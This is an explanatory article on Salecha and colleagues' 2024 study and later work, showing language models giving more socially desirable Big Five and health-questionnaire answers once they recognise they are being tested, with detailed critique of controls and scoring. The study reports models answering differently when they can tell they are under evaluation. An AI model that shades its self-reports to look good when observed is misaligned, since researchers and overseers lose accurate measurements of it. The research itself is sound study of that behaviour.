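# How Salecha and coauthors tested language models with a Big Five personality questionnaire (PNAS Nexus, 2024)

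## The question and the questionnaire

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Researchers now give them questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Some want a personality profile of the model itself, to compare with those of other models. Others hope that models could replace human participants in psychological experiments. Both groups need answers that do not depend much on how the questions are presented.

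In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model answers personality items differently when it can tell that it is taking a personality test. They gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They varied the number of items in each prompt, because a personality survey is much easier to recognise from twenty items than from one. With more items in the prompt, the answers of all eight models moved towards the personality that people tend to approve of.

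The six authors worked at Stanford, New York University, the University of Pennsylvania and the company Receptiviti. They posted a preprint in May 2024 and revised the manuscript in November, and PNAS Nexus published it in December 2024 as *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*. This account follows the accepted manuscript. The manuscript dates all the experiments to between 1 August and 1 December 2023, but at least the runs on its two Claude 3 models must have come later, because those models' version names carry the date 29 February 2024. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, but anyone repeating the work should rely on the version names.

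The authors seem to have noticed the effect before they framed the question. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias “exceeds typical human standards”*, an article on the news site PsyPost, that two of them came across it while trying out various psychological tests on models. It is normal for research to start this way, but it makes the controls more important, since the experiments were built around something the authors had already noticed.

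### Five traits, and the end that people prefer

The Big Five are five broad traits with which psychologists summarise how people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The statements in a typical questionnaire give a quick idea of each. These come from the Mini-IPIP, a 20-item short form that *Evaluation of a coaching workshop*, a study of exam anxiety among veterinary nursing students, reprints:

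- openness: "I have a vivid imagination"
- conscientiousness: "I get chores done right away"
- extraversion: "I am the life of the party"
- agreeableness: "I sympathise with others' feelings"
- neuroticism: "I have frequent mood swings"

Salecha and colleagues write that most Big Five questionnaires are evaluative, meaning that people prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits. Psychologists originally meant the traits to be neutral descriptions, with a high score no better than a low one. But some of the statements describe things that make a person easy to live with, such as sympathising with others and doing the chores. Few people would want to be high in neuroticism, which Salecha and colleagues describe as negativity and vulnerability to stress, or to live with someone who is.

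If models lean towards social approval, their neuroticism scores should fall and their scores on the other four traits should rise. A rise in all five scores, or changes with no clear pattern, would not fit this prediction.

The socially desirable directions come from research on people. Salecha and colleagues did not ask a panel of readers, or the models, to rate how flattering each item is, and they labeled whole traits rather than items. Hardly anyone will object to the label for neuroticism. The one for extraversion is probably the most debatable of the five, since plenty of people think well of someone quiet. The manuscript cites a 2022 article on the evaluative character of the questionnaires by Wood, Anglim and Horwood, who had already developed a less evaluative Big Five measure. Running that measure alongside the standard one would have tested fairly directly whether social approval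 drives the change, because if it does, the change should be smaller on the less evaluative measure. Salecha and colleagues used only the standard questionnaire and its variants, and they acknowledge that less evaluative measures may not produce the same effect.

### Two kinds of distorted answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that society approves of. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, the university's account of the study, explains it with surveys about drug use, sexual behaviour and earnings, where people's answers may be inaccurate. The distortion is milder on a personality questionnaire, where, for example, a man who leaves the washing-up until morning might give himself a 5 on "I get chores done right away".

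Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. For example, a respondent in a hurry might agree with both "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot".

Pairs of opposed statements show that the man has read his item closely and the woman has barely read hers. If they are given "I often forget to put things back in their proper place", the man will disagree because agreeing would make him look bad, while the woman will agree with this statement too.

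Applying these ideas to a language model takes some care. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, a later study that takes up the finding, defines the bias in people as giving favourable responses "rather than reflecting their true feelings or behaviors". Researchers can in principle check a person's answers against their behaviour, but they have no agreed measure of how conscientious GPT-4 really is, or of whether the word applies to it.

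A flattering profile on its own therefore proves little. In 2026 *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reported average scores from 20 runs of another Big Five questionnaire on each of three OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 4.69 out of 5 on conscientiousness, against 3.55 for a human comparison group, and 2.11 on neuroticism, against 3.04. A reader could call that self-flattery. The same numbers would come from a model whose training has made it write, consistently, like a calm and diligent assistant. (Its extraversion, at 3.10, was slightly below the human 3.18, which suits the assistant reading a little better.)

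Salecha and colleagues have no true score to check a model's answers against, so they compare the model with itself. They give it the same items with more or less context and measure how far its scores move. They define bias as a movement towards the socially desirable end of each trait. The comparison can detect this movement without settling which set of answers is closer to the model's real character, which it cannot do. It also cannot show that a model wants anything, despite the headline on Stanford's account of the study.

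### A hundred statements from a public pool

The questionnaire is called Goldberg's (1999) IPIP representation of Costa and McCrae's NEO-PI-R domains. The NEO-PI-R is a Big Five questionnaire that Paul Costa and Robert McCrae published in 1992. Its "domains" are the five traits, each of which contains narrower "facets". The IPIP, or International Personality Item Pool, is a free public collection of personality statements that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg presented in 1996. It started with 1,252 items and had nearly doubled by 2014. Goldberg assembled statements from the pool to cover the same five traits as the NEO-PI-R.

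The IPIP website lists this set separately from Goldberg's Big-Five factor markers, an older family of scales that also has a long version with 20 items per trait. The two are easy to confuse but need different scoring keys.

Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them, on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" (1) to "Very Accurate" (5). *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, uses the same labels for a shorter, related questionnaire. The wording is slightly odd for a model. A model doesn't go to parties, so it may be unclear what an accurate answer would be to a statement about being the life of the party, and the model can always answer 3 to avoid committing.

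### Scoring a reverse-coded item

Agreeing with "I am the life of the party" counts towards extraversion, while agreeing with "I don't talk a lot" counts against it. Items like the second are called reverse-coded, and the scorer subtracts their answers from 6 before calculating the trait score. An answer of 5 becomes 1, 2 becomes 4, and 3 stays 3.

A fairly outgoing person might answer 4 to "I am the life of the party" and 2 to "I don't talk a lot". The first answer keeps its score of 4, and the second is reversed to 6 − 2 = 4, so both scores are on the outgoing side of the scale.

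The four extraversion items of the Mini-IPIP, two of them reverse-coded, are enough to compare this person with someone who answers 4 to everything.

| Item | Reverse-coded? | Outgoing person: answer → score | Answers 4 to everything: answer → score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party | no | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| I don't talk a lot | yes | 2 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| I talk to a lot of different people at parties | no | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
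| I keep in the background | yes | 2 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| Mean score | | 4 | 3 |

Blanket agreement lands exactly on the midpoint, and the same happens on any scale with equal numbers of both kinds of item. In general, suppose a trait has *p* ordinary items and *r* reverse-coded ones, and a tendency to agree adds *d* points to every answer. Each ordinary item then scores *d* higher and each reverse-coded item *d* lower, so the trait score changes by

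*d* × (*p* − *r*) / (*p* + *r*)

which is zero when *p* equals *r*. The cancellation assumes that the urge to agree is equally strong for both kinds of item and that no answer is already at 5, with no room to rise.

Reverse-scoring does not cancel out socially desirable answers. Someone who wants to seem outgoing gives 5 to the party item and 1 to the quiet one, and reverse-scoring turns that 1 into a 5. A balanced scale therefore removes the effect of acquiescence but keeps the effect of social desirability, which a study of social desirability needs.

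Not all 20-item scales are balanced, though. In an IPIP table for the factor markers, the set that the study did not use, agreeableness has 14 ordinary items and 6 reverse-coded ones, so someone who answers 4 throughout scores (14 × 4 + 6 × 2) / 20 = 3.4. Emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, has 5 ordinary items and 15 reverse-coded ones, so the same person scores 2.5, which is 3.5 for neuroticism. On those scales, agreeing with every item would look like social desirability on agreeableness and like its opposite on neuroticism.

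Salecha and colleagues used a 100-item questionnaire, which would have 20 items per trait if divided evenly. The main text of the manuscript leaves the item list to the supplement and does not give the share of reverse-coded items. The cancellation described above holds for this questionnaire only if its key is balanced. The researchers also ran versions in which all the items were keyed in the same direction, so they did not rely on balance alone.

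A midpoint score is also ambiguous. With one item per prompt, GPT-4 averaged 3.00 on extraversion. A model can get that score by answering 3 to every item, by answering 4 to every item on a balanced scale, or by mixing strong and weak answers that average out. Only the individual answers can distinguish these cases, and readers can check them because the authors put their verbatim exchanges with the models in a public repository.

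### Using a questionnaire that everyone knows

The main argument for using the Big Five here is that they are among the most studied differences between people. Salecha and colleagues used population norms to express changes in a model's score in human terms. Earlier studies had also applied the Big Five to models. *AI Psychometrics* had given six English-language models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and found their profiles "surprisingly homogeneous". Other groups had correlated models' trait scores with the text the models later produced, or had compared models' answers to a Big Five survey with people's in a kind of Turing test. Because Salecha and colleagues also used a Big Five questionnaire, they could relate their findings to this work, and they suggest that hidden social desirability may have influenced the correlations and the Turing test results.

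The two questionnaires can be compared by trait but not by item. The Big Five Inventory has fewer than half as many statements as the other questionnaire, and its answers run from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". A score of 4.1 on one is therefore not quite equivalent to a score of 4.1 on the other.

Human norms are only useful if the test measures something comparable in a model, and this is in dispute. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* presents evidence that models' responses deviate systematically from typical human ones, and concludes that their results can't be interpreted in the same way as a person's. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether Big Five inventories are suitable for describing models at all. This objection matters most for studies that only report a model's profile.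 It matters less for Salecha and colleagues, whose central claim is that models answer the same items differently depending on the other items presented with them. That would be a problem for anyone using the questionnaire on models, whatever the scores mean.

Another problem with using a famous questionnaire is that its statements are very probably in the models' training data. They have been on the open web for years, next to scoring keys that show which way each one counts. A model might therefore reproduce remembered material, such as a typical set of answers, when the researcher believes it is responding to the statement. Because of this concern, Salecha and coauthors repeated the survey with paraphrased items.

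Paraphrasing the questions addresses a model's memory of their exact wording but leaves its general familiarity with personality tests. The study needs that familiarity, because a model can react to being tested only if something in the prompt resembles a test it has encountered before. Salecha and colleagues expect the effect to extend to other measures as popular as the Big Five, but say it may be absent where the training data contain less about the subject. An obscure questionnaire would have prevented memorised answers but also removed much of what a model could recognise.

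## Varying the number of items per prompt

### One administration, step by step

Salecha and colleagues split the 100 items into batches and gave the model one batch per prompt. They call the number of items in a prompt the batch size, or Q_n. With a batch size of five, an administration runs like this:

1. The researchers take a fixed prompt template and insert the batch size and five statements. The instructions resemble those that people get, with answers on a five-point scale.
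2. The prompt asks the model to respond with exactly five numbers. This request is the only thing the researchers adapted for the models.
3. The model returns five numbers from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers start a new session, in which the model has no access to the earlier items or answers, and send the next five statements.

After 20 sessions the model has answered all 100 items once. That makes one trial, and the researchers ran 30 trials per model. The number of prompts this takes depends on the batch size:

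| Batch size | Prompts per trial | Prompts in 30 trials | Answers in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 150 | 3,000 |

Every batch size yields the same number of answers to the same items, so the trait scores are directly comparable.

The main results stop at 20 items per prompt. The manuscript compares 1 item with 20 for GPT-4, and 1 with 10 when comparing models. Salecha told Stanford HAI that the team also "asked all 100 questions at once", which would take only 30 prompts. It would have been useful to see that result next to the others, since people normally get the whole questionnaire at once. It would also show whether the shift levels off, which it may, because GPT-4's average shift was 0.71 points at 10 items and only 0.82 at 20.

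### Eight models and an impossible test period

The manuscript lists these models:

| Company | Model | Version given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 series | text-davinci-002 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 0613 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 0613 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | claude-3-opus-20240229 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | claude-3-haiku-20240229 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | chat-bison-001 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 70B Chat |
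| Meta | Llama 3 | 70B Instruct |

Llama 3 and the two Claude 3 models were released after the stated test period, which ended on 1 December 2023. Anthropic announced Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic unveils new Claude 3 AI models to beat OpenAI and Google* (2024). Haiku reached developers later; Willison, in *Claude 3*, describes it as not yet available through Anthropic's programming interface. Meta (2024) released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, four and a half months after the experiments had supposedly finished.

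The most likely explanation is that Salecha and coauthors added newer models and forgot to update the sentence about dates. It is therefore unclear when they tested the newest models, and the claim that more recent models show more bias depends partly on those models.

### The same items in different company

The researchers can give a model each statement in a separate session, so that it has only that statement and the instructions to go on. They can't do this with a person, who still remembers rating "I am the life of the party" when "I don't talk a lot" comes up, and who by the tenth statement has a good idea of what the questionnaire is about.

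The items and the scoring are the same at every batch size, so if a trait score changes by more than chance variation, the cause must be what surrounds an item in the prompt. Presentation usually has little effect on people's scores. IPIP tells users that small differences in administration don't profoundly affect research results, and that the order of items generally matters little. Splitting up the questionnaire is a bigger change, but it leaves the wording of every item intact, and it changed the scores of all eight models.

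The context for each item also includes the model's own earlier answers. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so the twentieth answer in a batch depends on the previous 19 answers as well as the 20 statements. A model that happened to start with a few flattering answers might simply keep giving flattering ones.

Stanford HAI blurs this distinction when it describes models as bending their answers once they have "answered a handful of questions". In the procedure above, the model receives the entire batch before it answers anything. If the shift comes from recognising the questionnaire, even the first answer in a batch of twenty should be more desirable than the answer to the same item alone. If it comes from the model staying consistent with its earlier answers, the shift should be small at the start of the batch and grow towards the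 end. The manuscript's main text reports only whole trait scores, but anyone could check this with the published transcripts.

### Asking the models where the items come from

Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that they are taking a personality test and change their answers as a result. To test this explanation, they first showed models randomly selected items from the questionnaire to see whether they could identify the source. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy was 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

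Five items are enough for at least the better models to recognize a personality test. Salecha and coauthors' explanation depends on this recognition. If GPT-4 had been unable to identify the items, it would be hard to argue that it had adjusted its answers to suit a personality test.

But a model that can name the questionnaire's source when asked may not use that information when it simply fills in the questionnaire. The recognition test adds a question that is absent from the ordinary administration, and that question may itself prompt the recognition.

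The accuracy figures would also be more informative with a comparison set, but the main text doesn't mention one. A model that labeled any list of first-person statements a personality survey would get a perfect score on this test. Testing the models with five statements from a job application or a health questionnaire would show how often they mislabel other lists this way.

Salecha and coauthors add that a model's ability to identify the survey seems to be associated with the size of its bias. GPT-4 and Llama 3 fit this pattern, as they are among the best at recognising the survey and have the two largest shifts. The other models fit less well. PaLM 2 recognised the survey more often than GPT-3.5 but shifted less, and Claude 3 Haiku shifted less than either. (The manuscript's text gives one recognition figure for "Claude 3", so Haiku may have recognised the survey less often than the larger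 Opus.) Even a clear association would be weak evidence that recognition causes the bias, because more capable models could be both better at recognising questionnaires and more consistent in answering as a pleasant assistant would.

### Telling GPT-4 what it is taking

In a second, better test, the researchers went back to one item per prompt but told the model that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. GPT-4's answers became more socially desirable, by about as much as when it got five items at once without being told this.

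In this comparison, the number of items is the same with and without the label. The prompt contains no neighbouring statements or earlier answers for GPT-4 to be consistent with, and the label is the only added text. Information about the test was therefore enough to change GPT-4's answers. Johannes Eichstaedt, a coauthor, told Stanford HAI that this confirmed that models "catch on".

Telling a model what the survey is can shift its scores, but this doesn't confirm how much of the shift in larger batches comes from recognizing the survey. The size of the effect suggests that recognition may not explain all of it. A model that has been told what the survey is has nothing left to infer, yet telling GPT-4 shifted its scores only about as much as giving it five items did. GPT-4 could already identify the survey from five items over 90% of the time, so more items had little room to improve recognition,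 but its scores still differed between ten and twenty items. Either something else in the longer prompts contributes, or recognition comes in degrees and twenty statements make it much clearer what a good answer would look like.

Besides revealing an evaluation, the label "Big Five" may lead a model to write answers like the ones it has seen next to that technical term in textbooks, scoring keys and sample profiles. This could happen whether or not anything in the process resembles wanting approval. Eichstaedt, one of the coauthors, gives a similar explanation. He thinks that models have seen the behaviour in their training data and that later training on human feedback reinforced it, though he adds that nobody trained them to answer personality surveys in a particular way.

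Other labels would help separate these possibilities. The researchers could tell the model that the statement comes from a Big Five survey whose answers nobody will evaluate, or from a collection of sample sentences for language learners. If the first wording produced the full shift and the second produced none, familiarity with the questionnaire would look more important than the prospect of being judged. Running the label test on more models would also help, since the manuscript refers to "the LLMs" in general but the figure shows only GPT-4.

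### How blind is a single-item prompt?

The comparison assumes that a model given one item per prompt doesn't know it is taking a personality test, but that depends on the instructions. The exact prompts are in the supplement, but the manuscript describes them as akin to those for human participants, which reveal a lot about the kind of test being given. IPIP's sample instructions, which researchers have used in dozens of published studies, ask respondents to describe themselves as they honestly see themselves, compared with people of the same sex and roughly the same age, and promise that the answers will stay confidential. Most readers who saw those instructions above "Am the life of the party" and a scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate" would guess that this is a personality test.

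If the study's prompts were anything like this, GPT-4 may have had some idea of the purpose even at a batch size of one. This would not create a false shift, because the same instructions appear at every batch size. It would make the measured shift too small, since the starting point would already include some of the effect. The label test suggests that the hint was incomplete at most, because GPT-4 still moved when the prompt named the survey outright. (One part of the instructions does change with the batch. A request for exactly twenty numbers looks more like a questionnaire than a request for exactly one.)

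A model could also lean towards desirable answers all the time, whether or not it is being tested. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) calls idealised answers unsurprising, given that developers train most models to be helpful and to avoid giving offence. This training presumably affects both a single answer and a batch of twenty. Comparing batch sizes cannot reveal a lean that is equally strong in all of them, so a model whose answers shift little may still be giving socially desirable ones.

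### Prompt length, and a second study

A prompt with twenty items is longer than a prompt with one, and the extra length might affect the answers even if the model doesn't recognise a test. This problem also arises in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, which Andrew O'Malley of the University of St Andrews published in November 2026. In April 2025 he gave four health questionnaires to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. He sent each item in a separate call in one condition and the whole questionnaire together in the other. He collected 100 complete trials for each combination of model, questionnaire and condition, and replaced any reply in which a model refused to give a number, which sometimes happened with questions about self-harm.

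The models were not describing themselves. The prompt asked them to imagine being "a random member of the public". The ranges below cover the average scores of the four models:

| Questionnaire | One item per prompt | Whole questionnaire | Published population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety, 0 to 21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| PHQ-9 (depression, 0 to 27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
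| AUDIT (alcohol use, higher is worse) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| FANTASTIC (lifestyle, out of 100, higher is better) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the scores moved significantly in the desirable direction when the model saw the whole questionnaire. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini's average rose from 2.5 to 5.2, meaning it reported more drinking.

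O'Malley warns against treating the 100 trials as 100 respondents, because a model gives nearly the same answers each time. The trials show that the difference between the conditions is reliable for that model, but they don't measure variety among people. The same caution applies to the 30 trials in the Big Five study.

He offers three explanations for the shift, which could all operate together:

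- **Recognition.** The model identifies an evaluation, and this triggers behaviour that it learned in safety training. This is the social desirability account.
- **Register.** The longer prompt pulls the answers towards a more formal, clinical style, with no inference about being evaluated.
- **Balance.** Positive and negative items in the same prompt even out its overall tone and push the answers towards the middle of the scale.

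O'Malley checks the last of these against his data. With one item per prompt, the average answer was between 1.9 and 2.3 on the anxiety questionnaire and between 1.5 and 1.9 on the depression questionnaire. Both use a scale from 0 to 3, so these averages were at or somewhat above the midpoint of 1.5. Some of the apparent severe anxiety or depression may therefore come from a model with no context choosing a middle answer. The same may be true of GPT-4's single-item scores in the Big Five study, since four of the five were within about a third of a point of the midpoint, 3.

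The alcohol answers don't fit this pattern, and O'Malley concludes that middling answers cannot explain his results as a whole. His conclusion seems right, but one of his reasons is weak. He says the o1 models' single-item answers were well above the midpoint of the alcohol scale, the AUDIT, but they averaged 11.7 and 13.1 on a scale whose midpoint is 20. The depression scores are better evidence against the balance explanation. GPT-4o started exactly at the midpoint of 13.5 and fell to 7.3 when it got the whole questionnaire, whereas a push towards the middle would have kept it at 13.5.

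Another possibility is that the full questionnaire may have given the models enough context to answer more realistically. All 14 significant shifts in the desirable direction in O'Malley's study also brought the scores closer to the published population means. A random member of the public is not moderately to severely anxious, so a model that scores 8 on the anxiety questionnaire plays that role somewhat better than one that scores 14. O'Malley did not compare the scores with these means statistically, because the means come from specific groups of people and his prompt specified no age or sex.

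The Big Five results are harder to explain in this way. GPT-4's neuroticism score started at 2.87 and fell to 2.02 with twenty items per prompt. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports an average of 3.04 for its human comparison group. The two studies used different questionnaires, but GPT-4 seems to have moved away from the human average.

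O'Malley considers recognition the simplest explanation because the label test produced a shift with a single item. He acknowledges that the test used personality items and that his own design cannot separate recognition from prompt length. One of his proposals for future work is to separate them by surrounding an item with neutral filler until the prompt is as long as the full questionnaire. If "I get chores done right away" got the same answer among nineteen neutral sentences as it does alone, and a higher one among nineteen personality items, prompt length could not explain the difference.

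## Controls for order, wording, agreement and randomness

Salecha and colleagues checked four other explanations for the shift: the order of the items, the models' memory of the exact sentences, a tendency to agree, and the randomness of the output. They did not try neutral filler. In the main text, they give figures only for agreement and report without figures that the shift persisted in the other three checks.

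### Shuffling the items

An answer can depend on the question before it. Someone who has just claimed to sympathise with others' feelings may find it awkward to then admit to having a sharp tongue. If a few such pairs of adjacent questions caused the shift in scores, it would be a result of the question order.

The researchers therefore put the items in three different orders. If each trait has 20 items, a batch of 20 looks like this:

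- **All items shuffled.** The batch has four items per trait on average, usually between two and six, so nearly every batch covers all five traits.
- **Items shuffled within each trait.** If the traits follow one another, the batch is the complete scale for one trait, such as twenty statements about being outgoing or quiet.
- **Original IPIP sequence.** The main text doesn't say whether this sequence groups the items by trait, as scoring keys usually do, or mixes them. The batch therefore resembles one of the other two, but with the same neighbours in every trial.

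The order had a minimal effect on the shift. GPT-4 and the others apparently don't need a particular neighbour to give more flattering answers, or a batch that covers the whole Big Five. (With one item per prompt there is no order within the prompt, so the three versions can differ only in the larger batches.)

Shuffling leaves the model's earlier answers in place, though, so a model whose answers become more flattering as it goes along could show that drift in any order. The result also concerns averages, so a statement might score higher after one statement and lower after another without changing the trait score.

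### Paraphrases written by hand

Memorized answers could also shift the scores. Web pages that reproduce the questionnaire list its statements together, so a batch of twenty statements resembles such a page more than a single statement does. A longer batch might therefore make the model more likely to repeat answers from such pages in its training data. If those answers were flattering, the scores would look better as batch size increased, even if the model had not inferred that it was being evaluated.

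To test whether the bias came from recall of exact sentences, the researchers paraphrased the questionnaire items by hand. "I get chores done right away" might become "I do household jobs as soon as they come up" (an invented example). The paraphrased items produced similar levels of bias, which is decent evidence against that explanation.

The models may still have recognised the paraphrased items as part of a personality test. The main text doesn't report a recognition test using the paraphrases. If models recognised them less often but their answers shifted just as much, recognition would look less important. The main text also omits the number of paraphrased versions, the models that received them and the size of each shift.

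### Turning every item the same way

Acquiescence is well documented in surveys of people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size, and mentions that people may agree because they don't want to contradict the assumed authority of the questionnaire. If so, agreeing is a way of behaving acceptably, and acquiescence overlaps with social desirability bias. Salecha and colleagues cite earlier work that documented acquiescence in language models, but a 2024 study by Tjuatja and coauthors, the first to compare models with people on this point, found no consistent pattern.

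The researchers rewrote the questionnaire in two ways. Agreeing with an item always raises the trait score in one version and always lowers it in the other, because the second version's items contain negations, along the lines of "I am not the life of the party".

If larger batches only made GPT-4 more inclined to agree with statements, its answer to that negated item might rise from 3 to 3.5. After reverse-scoring, its extraversion score on the item would fall from 3 to 2.5. In the all-reversed version, scores for all five traits would fall in the same way. The lower scores would look worse for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and better only for neuroticism.

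| Version | Acquiescence alone predicts | Social desirability alone predicts | Average shift reported for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding | No change, if the key is balanced | Desirable shift | 0.82 |
| All positively coded | All five traits rise | Desirable shift | 0.76 |
| All reverse-coded | All five traits fall | Desirable shift | 0.37 |

(A figure caption in the manuscript gives 0.81 and 0.38 for the first and last rows.)

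The averages for the standard questionnaire ignore plus and minus signs. If the coding experiment uses the same measure, the direction of the shift can't be determined from 0.37 alone. But Salecha and colleagues describe the result as a reduced bias, meaning a smaller shift in the desirable direction. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items, can't produce that shift by itself. It also can't explain why the shift is as large with standard coding, where its effects should mostly cancel out, as it is when all the items are positively coded.

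Salecha and coauthors conclude only that the effects "cannot be entirely attributed to acquiescence bias". Reverse-coding cut the shift by more than half, so a tendency to agree might still contribute.

### Do the two biases add up?

A simple model can test that possibility. Suppose a larger batch moves every trait *s* points in the desirable direction and, through acquiescence, adds *a* points to every answer.

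With all items positively coded, the four desirable traits rise by *s* + *a*, while neuroticism falls by only *s* − *a*. The average shift is therefore

(4(*s* + *a*) + (*s* − *a*)) / 5 = *s* + 0.6*a*

With all items reverse-coded, the signs of *a* flip and the average is *s* − 0.6*a*. On a balanced questionnaire the acquiescence cancels, leaving *s*. The standard version should therefore land midway between the other two:

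(0.76 + 0.37) / 2 ≈ 0.57

The observed shift was 0.82. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes a balanced key, which the main text doesn't confirm. The two equations give *a* ≈ 0.33. With that value, an uneven key could make the model fit only if almost nine out of ten items were worded so that agreeing is the flattering answer.

So negation must change something besides the direction of agreement. Salecha and colleagues note that reverse-coded items load on separate factors from positively coded ones, meaning that answers to the reverse-coded items vary together as if those items measured something of their own. They add that reverse-coded items probably occupy a different region of semantic space. This could explain why reverse-coded items shift less, but it doesn't explain the 0.82, because a standard questionnaire that is half reverse-coded would then also fall about midway,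 at 0.57.

A more promising possibility is that the rewritten negations differ from the questionnaire's own reverse-coded items. Many reverse-coded IPIP items, such as "I keep in the background", contain no negation. Suppose the researchers kept such items as they were and negated only the rest. If the original items of both kinds shift by 0.82, the newly negated half must average 2 × 0.37 − 0.82 = −0.08, or almost no shift. This rough estimate ignores any influence of the other items in the batch, but it is a reason to examine the negated sentences first.

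Answers to the negated statements might shift so little for at least two reasons. GPT-4 may misread some of the statements, since claiming to be outgoing now requires disagreeing with a negative. Or a page full of "I am not" and "I do not" may look less like a familiar personality test, in which case the smaller shift would support the recognition account. The published transcripts might help to decide between these explanations, because if GPT-4 misreads the negations, its answers to a statement and to its negation should often conflict even with one item per prompt.

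The main text gives the change in scores for the rewritten versions but not the single-item scores they started from. Those scores would also help, because a version that starts closer to the desirable end has less room to move. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* makes the related criticism that most existing work on this bias reports overall score shifts, which makes it hard to distinguish a change in the trait itself from the effects of social desirability and other response styles.

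### Temperature

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the temperature setting controls how it chooses among them. At 0 it gives the most probable answer every time. At 1 it chooses in proportion to the probabilities, and at higher settings it chooses unlikely answers more often.

A temperature of 0 can exaggerate a tiny change in a model's answer probabilities. For example, a model might assign 51% to an answer of 3 and 49% to an answer of 4 when given one item alone, and the reverse when given twenty items together. At temperature 0 its answer would change from 3 to 4, while at temperature 1 its average answer would only rise from 3.49 to 3.51. Very high temperatures shrink any shift, because they spread the answers more evenly over the scale and pull the average towards 3.

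Salecha and colleagues used temperatures of 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 and found the bias across this range, so it does not depend on one particular setting. The main text does not specify the shift at each temperature, which temperature produced the headline scores, or whether all eight models ran at all four settings. Providers set their own upper limits on temperature, and it is unclear whether all of them accepted 1.2.

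*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* later reported a similar result. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o a 44-item Big Five questionnaire at temperatures of 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. GPT-5 has no meaningful temperature setting, so they varied its reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. Both settings changed how much the scores varied between runs, but the average trait scores stayed largely the same.

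The study did not compare batch sizes, so it offers only indirect support. If temperature hardly affects a model's average score in either condition, it can't much affect the difference between the two averages. Anyone repeating the 2024 experiment on GPT-5 would have to make the same substitution.

Random answering is an even less likely explanation, because Salecha and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 for each trait scale and above 0.93 for all 100 items. Alpha measures how far the answers to a set of items rise and fall together, and researchers usually consider 0.7 adequate. A high alpha doesn't show that the answers are honest, since a general tendency to give flattering answers would also make the items move together, even those that belong to different traits. Alpha also increases with the number of items, so with 100 items an average correlation of just 0.12 between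 them is enough for an alpha of 0.93.

### From reverse-coding to several kinds of measure

Salecha and coauthors recommended reverse-coding as a remedy in their May 2024 preprint. In the revised manuscript, they still report that only reverse-coding seemed to reduce the bias, but they now advise researchers to combine different measures, experiments and sources of data. For example, researchers could compare a model's questionnaire answers with its behaviour on a task.

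Reverse-coding reduced the shift in scores to 0.37 points, but nobody knows why. If GPT-4 simply misreads negated statements, reverse-coding adds errors that happen to hide the bias. The smaller shift is an improvement only if the scores still measure what the researcher wants to know.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

In February 2026, Kensuke Okada, Yui Furukawa and Kyosuke Bunji proposed a different remedy in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. Their questionnaire shows two statements at a time and asks which describes the respondent better, on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". The two statements belong to different traits but are about equally desirable, so choosing one over the other does little to make the respondent look better. Respondents compare statements instead of agreeing or disagreeing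 with each one, which also removes ordinary acquiescence, although a model could still prefer the left or right side.

The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement is for an adult, from 1 to 9. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs from 98 IPIP statements, balancing the five traits. The ratings within a pair differ by 0.03 on average and 0.18 at most. Some examples:

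| Statement | Rating | Paired with | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get chores done right away | 8.07 | Make friends easily | 8.07 |
| Am the life of the party | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy | 6.45 |
| Cut others to pieces | 1.00 | Dislike myself | 1.02 |

Using models to judge desirability is a little awkward, particularly since both were also among the models tested. As a check, the researchers had them rate 100 personality adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. This suggests that the models reflect average opinion well, but desirability depends on the setting. An employer, for example, may well prefer someone who gets chores done to someone who makes friends easily.

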